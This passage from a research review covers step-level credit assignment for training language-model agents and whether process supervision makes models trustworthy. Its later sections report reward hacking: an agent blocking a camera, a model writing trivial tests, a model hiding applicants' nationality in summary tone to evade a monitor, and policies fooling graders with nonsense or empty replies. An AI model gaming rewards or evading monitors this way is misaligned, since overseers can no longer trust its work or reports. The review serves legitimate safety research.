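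Comparing prefixes might also work better than forecasting the outcome of each one separately. Models that train on their own results learn to recognise hard tasks, but in Hathidara's experiments they hardly got better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A trainer could show the model two possible next steps from the same prefix, so that the problem's difficulty would be the same for both. Singh and colleagues tried such comparisons only on finished solutions.

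## How can progress be judged in long tasks with many actions?

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools. It runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Each such round is a *turn*. Progress is harder to judge midway through an agent's task than in a partial mathematics solution, which is fully visible, because part of the agent's situation is hidden and the trainer often cannot go back and try a different action. Several methods that assign credit to individual turns have nonetheless raised success rates by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points over GRPO, mostly with small models in simulated environments.

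### What changes when a model acts

Of the 56 credit assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 31 are wholly or partly for agents. Zhang's estimates of the length of one attempt suggest why:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| ALFWorld and WebShop (simulated chores and shopping) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| SWE-bench (real software projects) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
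| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

On the newer *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 17 leading models averaged 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes per run. GRPO would give every token a model writes in such a run the same credit, so it would penalize a wrong tool call at turn 3 no more than the dozens of sensible actions after it. Zhang describes an "echo trap" that other researchers observed when they trained agents this way, in which the agents settled into repeating the same safe actions.

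Grading each turn for correctness is seldom possible. Whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. A click on the wrong button may do no harm, because the agent can press "back". Partial information makes grading harder. An agent sees the results of a database query but not the database, so an action that looks foolish afterwards may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Of the methods in the 42 papers that Zhang examined most closely, 32 try to deal with the lack of a check on intermediate steps, but only 10 try to deal with hidden information.

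Sampled continuations, which work well for text, are also hard to use with agents. Feeding an agent's log back into the model does not restore the files it changed or the session it had open, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* cites irreversible actions and unpredictable responses as reasons that both human labels and sampled continuations are impractical for agents at scale.

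Unpredictable responses also make a step's advantage harder to measure. When a model only writes text, the advantage is exactly the value after the step minus the value before it. This no longer holds when, for example, an agent with a 0.55 chance of success sends a request to a website. With probability 0.8 the site answers and the chance rises to 0.70, and with probability 0.2 the site times out and the chance falls to 0.20. The action is worth 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, so its advantage is +0.05, but the observed change is either +0.15 or −0.35. The difference between the observed change and the advantage is due to luck and averages out only over many attempts.

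### When the log cannot show whether an action helped

More attempts do not always solve the problem. Zhang proves that the text, actions and outcomes together may not be enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. The proof is a small example, which is easier to follow as a story about a server.

An agent has to repair a server that is equally likely to be frozen or running on outdated settings. It can restart the server or reload the settings. A picture on a dashboard tells the agent which fault the server has, but the log records only text, so every logged attempt begins with the same words. The agent always restarts the server when it is frozen and reloads the settings when they are outdated, and it always succeeds. The log therefore shows 50% restarts, 50% reloads and no failures.

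Two quite different worlds would produce that log:

| | Restarting fixes | Reloading fixes | Effect of restarting instead of reloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | both faults | only outdated settings | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| World 2 | only frozen servers | both faults | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Restarting is the better habit in the first world and the worse one in the second. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action, which it never did. No method that uses only the log can distinguish the two worlds, however many attempts the log contains.

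The trainer could tell the two worlds apart with a single experiment. If it restores a frozen server and reloads the settings, the repair would fail in World 1 and succeed in World 2. Zhang also shows that, in general, if the trainer restores the same state, runs each action from it and continues in the same way afterwards, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect for that way of continuing.

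The example works only if the agent's choice is linked to something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the agent saw, and the agent picks its action by random sampling, then its choice cannot depend on the hidden fault, and comparing enough attempts is fair. So the result is less of a concern for a policy learning from its own complete records than for a trainer who uses incomplete records, or records of work by people who knew more than they wrote down.

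### Comparing actions from the same state

An agent may return to the same web page or room, whereas a written solution never returns to an earlier prefix. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that uses these repeated states to credit single actions without a critic or extra attempts. GiGPO searches a group of attempts at one task for identical environment states, then compares what happened after each action taken there.

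Suppose four attempts reach the same page. Two take action A and both succeed, while the other two take action B and only one succeeds. The mean outcome is 3/4 = 0.75, so each A gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The successful B also gets +0.25 and the failed B gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so B averages −0.25.

If these four were the whole group, GRPO would give exactly the same credits. The comparison adds something when other attempts never reach the page. Say the group has eight attempts and the other four all fail elsewhere, so the group's mean is 3/8 = 0.375. GiGPO adds the two kinds of credit:

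$$A = A_{\text{attempt}} + \omega\,A_{\text{step}}$$

The weight ω was 1 in the experiments. Leaving out any division by the standard deviation, the credits for the action at the shared page are:

| Action | Whole attempt (as in GRPO) | Same page | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds (two attempts) | +0.625 | +0.25 | +0.875 |
| B, succeeds | +0.625 | +0.25 | +0.875 |
| B, fails | −0.375 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
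| Average for B | +0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

Under GRPO, action B gets positive credit on average, but only because attempts that reach this page do better than attempts that don't. Comparing the actions taken at the page removes this effect and shows that B is the worse choice.

One attempt can also visit a state several times. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent on a page of search results opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. GiGPO discounts the final reward by the number of steps remaining, so the right click gets a higher return than the wrong one. With a discount of 0.9, if the purchase comes two steps after the right click and four steps after the wrong one, their returns are 0.81 and 0.66, while "next page" gets 0. Subtracting the mean of the three leaves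 credits of +0.32, +0.17 and −0.49. The order is sensible, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the failed click lowers the mean.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and averaged the success rates over three runs. These are the results for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Model and task | PPO with a critic | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
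| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The gains over GRPO were 9 to 13 points, and the extra arithmetic took about half a second of each six-minute update. Removing either kind of credit made the results clearly worse.

GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld more than 65% of them did, partly because an untrained agent gets stuck in loops. After ten rounds of training, over a fifth of the states had at least ten visits. Two agents editing a large program would seldom leave it in exactly the same state, and when no state recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar, but they did not test this. Matching also compares only what the environment displays, so it treats two agents on the same page as being in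 the same state, even though they may have learned different things or have different numbers of turns left.

### Promise and progress

A learned grader can score states that occur only once. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that such a grader should predict both the progress each action makes and its *promise*, their term for the chance of success after the action. In their example, an agent must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page is a necessary step, even though it takes the agent away from the page with the comments.

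If *M* is the grader's prediction after a turn and *Q̂* is the target, the training loss for turn *t* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The left-hand term is for promise and the right-hand term is for progress. Suppose the true chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60. One grader predicts 0.40 and then 0.50, and another predicts 0.60 and then 0.50. Both are off by 0.10 each time, so they have the same loss for promise. But the first grader's predictions rise by 0.10, just as the true chance does, so its progress loss is 0. The second grader's predictions fall by 0.10, which gives a progress loss of (−0.10 − 0.10)² = 0.04. The first grader is therefore much better for credit assignment.

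Xi and colleagues compute their training targets from 16 attempts per task, using temporal-difference learning with generalized advantage estimation. This avoids restarting the environment mid-task. Producing labels from sampled continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and graders trained on these labels did worse.

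Most of the measured gains come from using the grader to guide a search, without further training the policy. On WebShop, a 3B model kept the eight best partial attempts at each turn and tried eight actions from each. It succeeded on 76.0% of 100 tasks with AgentPRM as the grader and 54.5% with a grader trained only to predict each step's value. On TextCraft, a crafting game, it succeeded on 56.7% and 44.3%, but on BabyAI the two graders were almost equal. Xi and colleagues also trained the 3B model with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft. Training was steadier and results were better with AgentPRM's scores than with those of the other graders, but they plot these runs without discussing the size of the gain. A policy in training can learn to exploit a grader, so the search results are weaker evidence about training than their size suggests.

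*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes a separate method also called AgentPRM. This one does use sampled continuations, which is feasible in a simulator that can be restarted. In ALFWorld, 3B models trained with it outperformed strong baselines built on GPT-4o.

### Judging a step once the outcome is known

AgentPRM's grader has to predict what each action will lead to. Judging a finished attempt is easier because the results of each action are known. Training can use this approach because the trainer doesn't need the credit for each action until the attempt is over.

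The idea comes from *hindsight credit assignment*, a method from 2019 that asks how much more often the policy takes an action in successful attempts than in attempts generally. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{success} \mid a) = P(\text{success}) \times \frac{P(a \mid \text{success})}{P(a)}$$

In the GiGPO example, four attempts reached the page and three succeeded. Action A appears in half of the four attempts and in two-thirds of the three successes, so its chance of success is 0.75 × (2/3)/(1/2) = 1. For B it is 0.75 × (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.5. Counting gives the same answers, but the formula is useful when a state occurs only once and there is nothing to count, provided that some model can estimate how likely the action was, given that the attempt succeeded.

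*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called HCAPO. According to Zhang, a language model reads the completed attempt and writes alternative continuations for each turn, so training doesn't require running the environment again. Another method, C3, replaces one turn with a default action and has a language model estimate how the attempt would have gone.

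These continuations are a model's guesses about an environment it cannot run. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome does not let a judge separate luck from contribution. If an agent guesses a file name correctly by luck, a judge who knows that the attempt succeeded may mistake the guess for good judgement. In the server example, a judge reading the text log could write a convincing account of why restarting was right, but that account would be wrong in World 2. Only a comparison with some restored states could show how often judges make such mistakes.

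An agent can also pick out its own important turns. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so agents have to summarise their earlier work periodically. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites its critical turns in these summaries. The trainer then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task, and uses the comparison to strengthen the credit of some of those turns. *Self-Credit* reports better results than the strongest earlier methods on difficult search questions and research tasks. The outcome still determines the basic credit, so an agent cannot succeed just by citing turns that look impressive.

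Measured gains are easier to find for methods that use another language model to judge each turn. Zhang reports that one of these, TARL, raised the pass rate on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools in conversation, by more than 6% over strong reinforcement learning baselines. TARL also mixed mathematics problems into the training, so the judge may not account for all of the gain.

### Testing the signals without training

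These methods are hard to compare by their published gains because each result also depends on the model, training settings and amount of computation. In *QVal*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) propose testing the step scores directly before training on them.

They take a state and several possible actions, and estimate the value of each action if a strong reference policy takes over afterwards. A method does well if it ranks the actions in the same order as these values. *SignalBench*, which appears to be an earlier version of the work, describes the same test in terms of correlation.

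In one case from the *signalbench alfworld* test data, the agent has to put a pepper shaker in a drawer and has just found one in a cabinet. Taking it has a value of 0.857, and the next action, going to a drawer, has a value of 0.9025. These are 0.95³ and 0.95², the values we would expect if the policy were sure to succeed and each remaining step reduced the reward by 5%. Another candidate for the earlier step was going to the drawer without the pepper shaker, which a useful signal should score lower than taking it.

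Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods for judging actions, from seven families including the model's own confidence, self-distillation and similarity between texts. They ran more than 1,200 evaluations across four environments and six open models. Simply prompting a language model to judge the action did consistently better than the recent specialised methods. Methods from the same family tended to perform similarly, and the pattern held across model sizes and for both text and images.

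This is compatible with the poor forecasts that agents make of their own success midway through a task, because QVal tests an easier judgement. The judge only has to say which of several actions from the same state is better.

QVal did not train any policy, so it cannot show that prompting gives the best training signal. Its actions were fixed in advance, whereas training pushes a policy toward actions that the judge overrates. The reference policy was also strong, and Setlur and colleagues found that a strong model's progress can be a poor guide for a weak learner. In addition, a ranking doesn't measure how much actions differ in value, so a method could order them perfectly and still give a trivial step nearly as much credit as a decisive one. QVal is still useful for rejecting bad signals without the compute needed to train a policy, and its results are a reason to compare every new method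 with simple prompting.

### Asking a general decision model

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the answers to such a question. Their judge is Jev 1.13, a commercial *decision model* that takes a description of a situation and a list of yes/no questions and returns a probability for each question. They did not train it for the task or give it any step labels.

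After each attempt, the judge receives the task and a log of every action and its result. For each step, it answers whether the step made progress towards completing the task, considering everything earlier in the log. The last line of the log states whether the attempt succeeded, so this is a hindsight method too. If *p* is the answer for a step, the step's credit is

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

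where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers for all steps in all attempts at that task. The trainer adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to whatever advantage the underlying method gives. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a step that the judge rates at 0.9 gets +2, and one that it rates at 0.1 gets −0.67.

The judge can credit individual actions even when every attempt fails. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop, and GRPO learned nothing about the task from those groups. In one failed attempt to heat a potato, the judge gave high scores to opening the fridge, opening the microwave and taking the potato, and scores near zero to actions that had no effect.

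On WebShop, the formula would have taught the agent to search without ever buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge gives most purchases a low score and most searches a high one. Suppose purchases average 0.2 and all steps together average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A fairly good purchase rated 0.35 would then get −0.5. Fan and colleagues noticed this problem before training by looking at the average score for each kind of action. They therefore compared purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, which changes the −0.5 in this example to +0.5. They also reduced the weight of the credit from 1 to 0.3.

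The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Fan and colleagues added the credit to GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, a later method that builds a graph of recurring states. The table gives success rates after 150 rounds of training.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with step credit | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
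| GiGPO with step credit | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with step credit | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The credit added 13 to 29 points to GRPO but only 2 to 7 to the methods that already credited single steps. Agents trained with it searched new places, while those trained with GRPO or GiGPO alone often kept returning to the same ones. A run on ALFWorld took less time than with GRPO, even including the wait for the judge, because attempts ended sooner. The judge's answers cost less than $20 per run.

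The gain for GRPO on ALFWorld appeared in all three runs and on all six types of task, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from assigning credit and how much from the judge's knowledge. If a capable outside model has already learned that a potato has to go into the microwave, its judgements can train a 1.5B model to do this, much as a human labeller's could. Fan and colleagues do not know what Jev was trained on, and its training data may have included these well-known environments. A judge with no more knowledge than the policy might help much less.

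The instructions in the question matter as well. On ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues instructed the judge not to count a return to a place the agent had already searched, unless there was a reason for it. Tasks that require finding two objects often involve going back, and on these tasks adding the credit lowered GiGPO's success rate from 81.1% to 67.8% and GraphGPO's from 86.7% to 82.8%. The wording may be the cause, though they did not test another version on these tasks. Unlike potential-based shaping, this credit can change which policy scores best, so an error in the question can have a lasting effect on the agent's behavior.

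The paper's title claims more than two simulated environments can support. Attempts on ALFWorld and WebShop are much shorter than those on real software projects, and a judge can read a fifty-step log of chores all at once. It would be harder to judge whether the fortieth edit to a large program made progress, because the evidence may be in files that the log doesn't include.

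## Does training on step judgements make a model more trustworthy?

Step judgements can help a model succeed more often, and some researchers hope they will also make it more trustworthy. A model trained only on results learns whatever methods get good results, including ones its developers would reject if they noticed them. If people approved each step instead, the model might learn to work in ways they understand. Experiments support a narrow version of this idea. Agents cheated less when an overseer judged each action without seeing its results and the action earned no credit for later rewards. But policies trained only on a learned grader's scores have usually learned to exploit flaws in the grader, sometimes within a hundred updates.

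### Judging the method instead of the result

The research organisation Ought (2022) set out the general case in an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to build AI systems that they could trust for the same kind of reason. An AI business adviser, for example, could learn from which decisions turned out to be profitable, or from which decisions a well-informed supervisor thought were good beforehand. (According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky credits the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.)

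Ought gives two reasons for training a system on judgements of its steps rather than on outcomes. First, some outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. Second, a trainer cannot write down a goal like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", and so has to reward some measure of whether things seem to be going well. A very capable system may find it easier to raise that measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what people want.

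Ought wants people to understand the role of every component in a system and to have reasons to expect each component to fulfil its role, which requires more than step grades. A process reward model is itself a large network, and nobody can trace its scores back to reasons, so Ought's argument supports using one only as far as its scores match those that careful people would give.

Ought also concedes that training a whole system on results almost always does better on any single measure. In vision and language research, systems trained end to end replaced the earlier structured ones. Ought expects strong pressure to make the same change elsewhere, unless developers learn to build competitive systems from understandable parts.

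When OpenAI announced its step-labelling results in 2023, it suggested that developers might not have to trade performance for safety. Researchers call the performance lost to a safety method an "alignment tax", and this loss discourages developers from using the method. OpenAI reported a negative tax in mathematics, because the grader trained on step labels picked more right answers, but said nobody knew whether this would hold in other fields. It also said that step rewards directly train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment did not test this, because the labels trained only the grader. Kim and colleagues' rule-based checks, which made a small model's answers match its reasoning more often, are better evidence, but only for school arithmetic and chess.

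### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that rewards foresight in roughly the way Ought had in mind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that come later. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

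where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can therefore still learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer, but it gains nothing from an action that sets up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues call such schemes *multi-step reward hacking*.

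In one test of MONA, an agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Suppose the honest solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20. The honest solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trick. Under MONA, the agent is trained only on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. Blocking the camera earns −0.01, and the overseer has no reason to approve it. The agent trained with MONA did not block the camera, while agents that optimised further ahead did.

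The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In the first, the model turned a programming request into test cases, then wrote a program that had to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For instance, if a program has to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers yes will pass. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

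In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA scored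 about as well as it could without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference to its decisions.

In all three tests, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received the same step rewards as agents trained with MONA, but they still cheated. Step rewards alone did not make the agents trustworthy. Farquhar and colleagues also had to stop later rewards from counting towards earlier steps.

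The loan test does not show that the monitor caused the model to hide its reasons. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded the nationality without mentioning it, probably because it tended not to mention it even before training. But the researchers expect monitors to cause hiding in more capable systems. If an agent sends out malicious code and a scanner's alarms reduce its reward, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. In general, rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a worse guide to what the model does.

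### What approval cannot include, and what it costs

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task from each summary, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent soon went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy's decisions reflected that tone.

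This rules out most of the inexpensive ways to grade steps. Sampled continuations, critics and graders that learn from final answers all judge steps by outcomes. They can identify which steps lead to success, but they would also credit the early steps of a successful cheat. The safety argument applies to grades from people, rules, or models that judge a step by its reasons.

MONA also gives up plans that the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and later proved to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a strange move that wins is a good one. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a strange action that scores well may be a discovery or a way of exploiting the measure. MONA discourages both,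 and people may not be able to tell them apart.

A trainer can compromise by letting the agent optimise a few steps ahead instead of one. In the grid world, looking further ahead made the agent more capable but also more likely to cheat. With noisier approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but some settings still gave good results without cheating. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose cheating people would fail to notice. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

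MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that stored the expected output for each test case. A model could also write something that the overseer wrongly approves of, which happens easily when the overseer is a learned grader.

### A perfect score for nonsense

In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described a training run in which one language model judged another's solutions to mathematics problems. The reward suddenly jumped until the model being trained appeared to have solved every problem. The judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from its training data.

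Karpathy said a policy will almost certainly find such weak points, so training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. Developers can teach the judge that "dhdhdhdh" deserves a zero, but the new judge will have other weak points. Karpathy thought these would probably become harder to find with each round. DeepSeek had given a similar reason for leaving process reward models out of R1.

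*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two such repairs. The researchers trained a judge model and rewarded it partly for writing critiques that resembled human ones. At first they measured how many of the human's points it covered, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also took irrelevant critiques into account, but after long training the model began repeating one critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They then added an instruction to check for repetition.

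Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two public process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the grader's scores as the reward. The Skywork grader predicts whether a solution will succeed. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the policy's accuracy never rose above 4%. The Qwen grader detects the first mistake and scores a solution by its worst step. Its score reached 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," a sentence that contains no mistake.

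Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain with the Skywork grader came from style by rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it cannot reflect much real improvement either, because the policy still solved almost no problems.

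AIME problems are much too hard for a policy this small, and checking its final answers would also have taught it little. The experiment shows how easily a policy can fool these graders, but it doesn't show how the graders would perform on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

The researchers also attacked the graders directly by searching for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same search had almost no success against the Qwen grader. Yet the Qwen grader gave a perfect score to an empty sentence, so a developer who tested only with added strings would have wrongly trusted it.

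### Adding up the grades or taking the lowest

A policy can exploit errors in step grades and also the way a trainer combines the grades. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the remedy used in PURE, taking the lowest step grade instead of the sum. Suppose a grader gives three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 because the third is wrong. The policy can raise the sum from 1.9 to 4.6 by adding three harmless steps worth 0.9 each, such as restating the question, but the lowest grade stays at 0.1.

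| Step grades | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

The padding more than doubles the sum, but the solution is still wrong. The minimum stays at 0.1, and the policy can raise it only by fixing or removing the third step.

PURE does not need a new training algorithm. It first changes each grade *r* to

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

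and then adds up the results as usual. With *T* = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest grade. The new total is about 0.101 for both solutions in the table.

Cheng and colleagues trained a grader on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When training summed the step grades, it collapsed at update 25, close to Karpathy's estimate. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. When training used the lowest step grade instead, accuracy rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained on final answers. On one of the tests, training on step grades also reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many updates.

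But at update 270, the policy trained on the minimum also began to exploit the grader. Its grades rose while its share of right answers fell sharply. It had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still keep the minimum high by writing almost nothing. The other policy had exploited the Qwen grader in the same way.

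### Accurate grades can also cause a collapse

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found a similar collapse with a reward that used no learned judge. At each step of a simulated household task, an agent predicted some features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A fixed rule checked the prediction, and the step's reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These changes mostly cancel over an attempt, so they could add at most 0.1 to the total reward, while completing the task earned 10.

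Although the bonus was small, every run that combined it with GRPO's division by the standard deviation collapsed. With models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the agents ended up predicting perfectly and completing no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise wouldn't just sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

Training collapses because each step's difference from the mean reward is divided by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction bonus may account for most of the differences in reward. Suppose the step rewards in such a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, and one step's reward is 0.04 above the mean. Dividing 0.04 by 0.02 gives that step a credit of +2. If the trainer makes the bonus ten times smaller, the standard deviation becomes 0.002 and the difference becomes 0.004,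 so the credit is still +2. Wang tried three bonus sizes across a tenfold range, and training collapsed with each.

Without the division, the 4B agent completed 51.6% of the tasks. An agent trained the same way but with no prediction reward completed 52.6%, so the reward did not help even when it caused no collapse. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the collapse occurred in eleven runs. The agents' predictions were accurate, so a better grader would not have helped. The reward measured something other than success at the task, and the training procedure gave it too much influence.

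### Keeping outcomes in charge

The most successful remedies so far use real outcomes to limit the grader's influence. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the final answers whenever a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. It uses the grader only when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO would learn nothing. At first, every attempt failed on 46% of the MATH problems with the 1.5B model. In these cases, *VeriGate* credits each step with its own grade and all later ones, much as *DeepSeekMath* did.

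The table gives the 1.5B model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One combined grade per attempt, always | 10.0% |
| One combined grade, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Step grades, always | 21.7% |
| Step grades, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the grader to failed groups mattered much more than keeping the step grades separate. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model. These figures average the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the improvements are 3.0 and 1.6.

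Another grader, Math-Shepherd, also scored solutions to hard problems, to check whether the policies were exploiting quirks of the grader used in training. A policy trained on combined grades scored 0.51 with its training grader but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. The closer agreement suggests that VeriGate's policy had learned fewer of the training grader's quirks. But both policies got fewer than 2% of these problems right, so VeriGate's higher score with Math-Shepherd is weak evidence of better reasoning.

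Another remedy is to phase out the process reward early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that learn to edit video with tools. When the weight on the process reward stayed constant, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. When the researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. The early process rewards left it reasoning at greater length and reflecting more often, but hardly improved its results.

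Cheng and colleagues instead mixed in some outcomes throughout training, giving PURE the correct answers to a tenth of its problems. Its average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, and the earlier cheating did not recur. Almost all of PURE's lead over training on answers alone came from one of the five tests, although it also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models.

### Who holds the standard?

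These remedies use outcomes in training to stop a policy from fooling its grader. MONA doesn't use later outcomes to reward earlier steps, because an agent could learn to exploit the outcome measure. Which approach is safer depends on whether the trainer trusts the outcome test more than the judge of the steps.

A *fixed outcome test* stays the same however persuasive a model becomes. But it misses anything it does not measure, such as the false rule that happened to give the right answer to the counting problem. It can also pass work it should reject. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, long and repetitive answers began to count as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. If the agent helps write the test, as in MONA's programming task, the test may check very little. For decisions whose effects take decades to appear, nobody can run the test in time.

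A human overseer can reject a bad method even when the result is good, and can judge a plan before anyone carries it out. But the overseer will miss good ideas that nobody yet understands and bad ones that sound convincing. Under MONA, an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Outside help can also mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the reward is high. A learned grader is a cheaper substitute for the overseer, but it can miss anything its training labels did not cover, such as a solution consisting of "Thank you."

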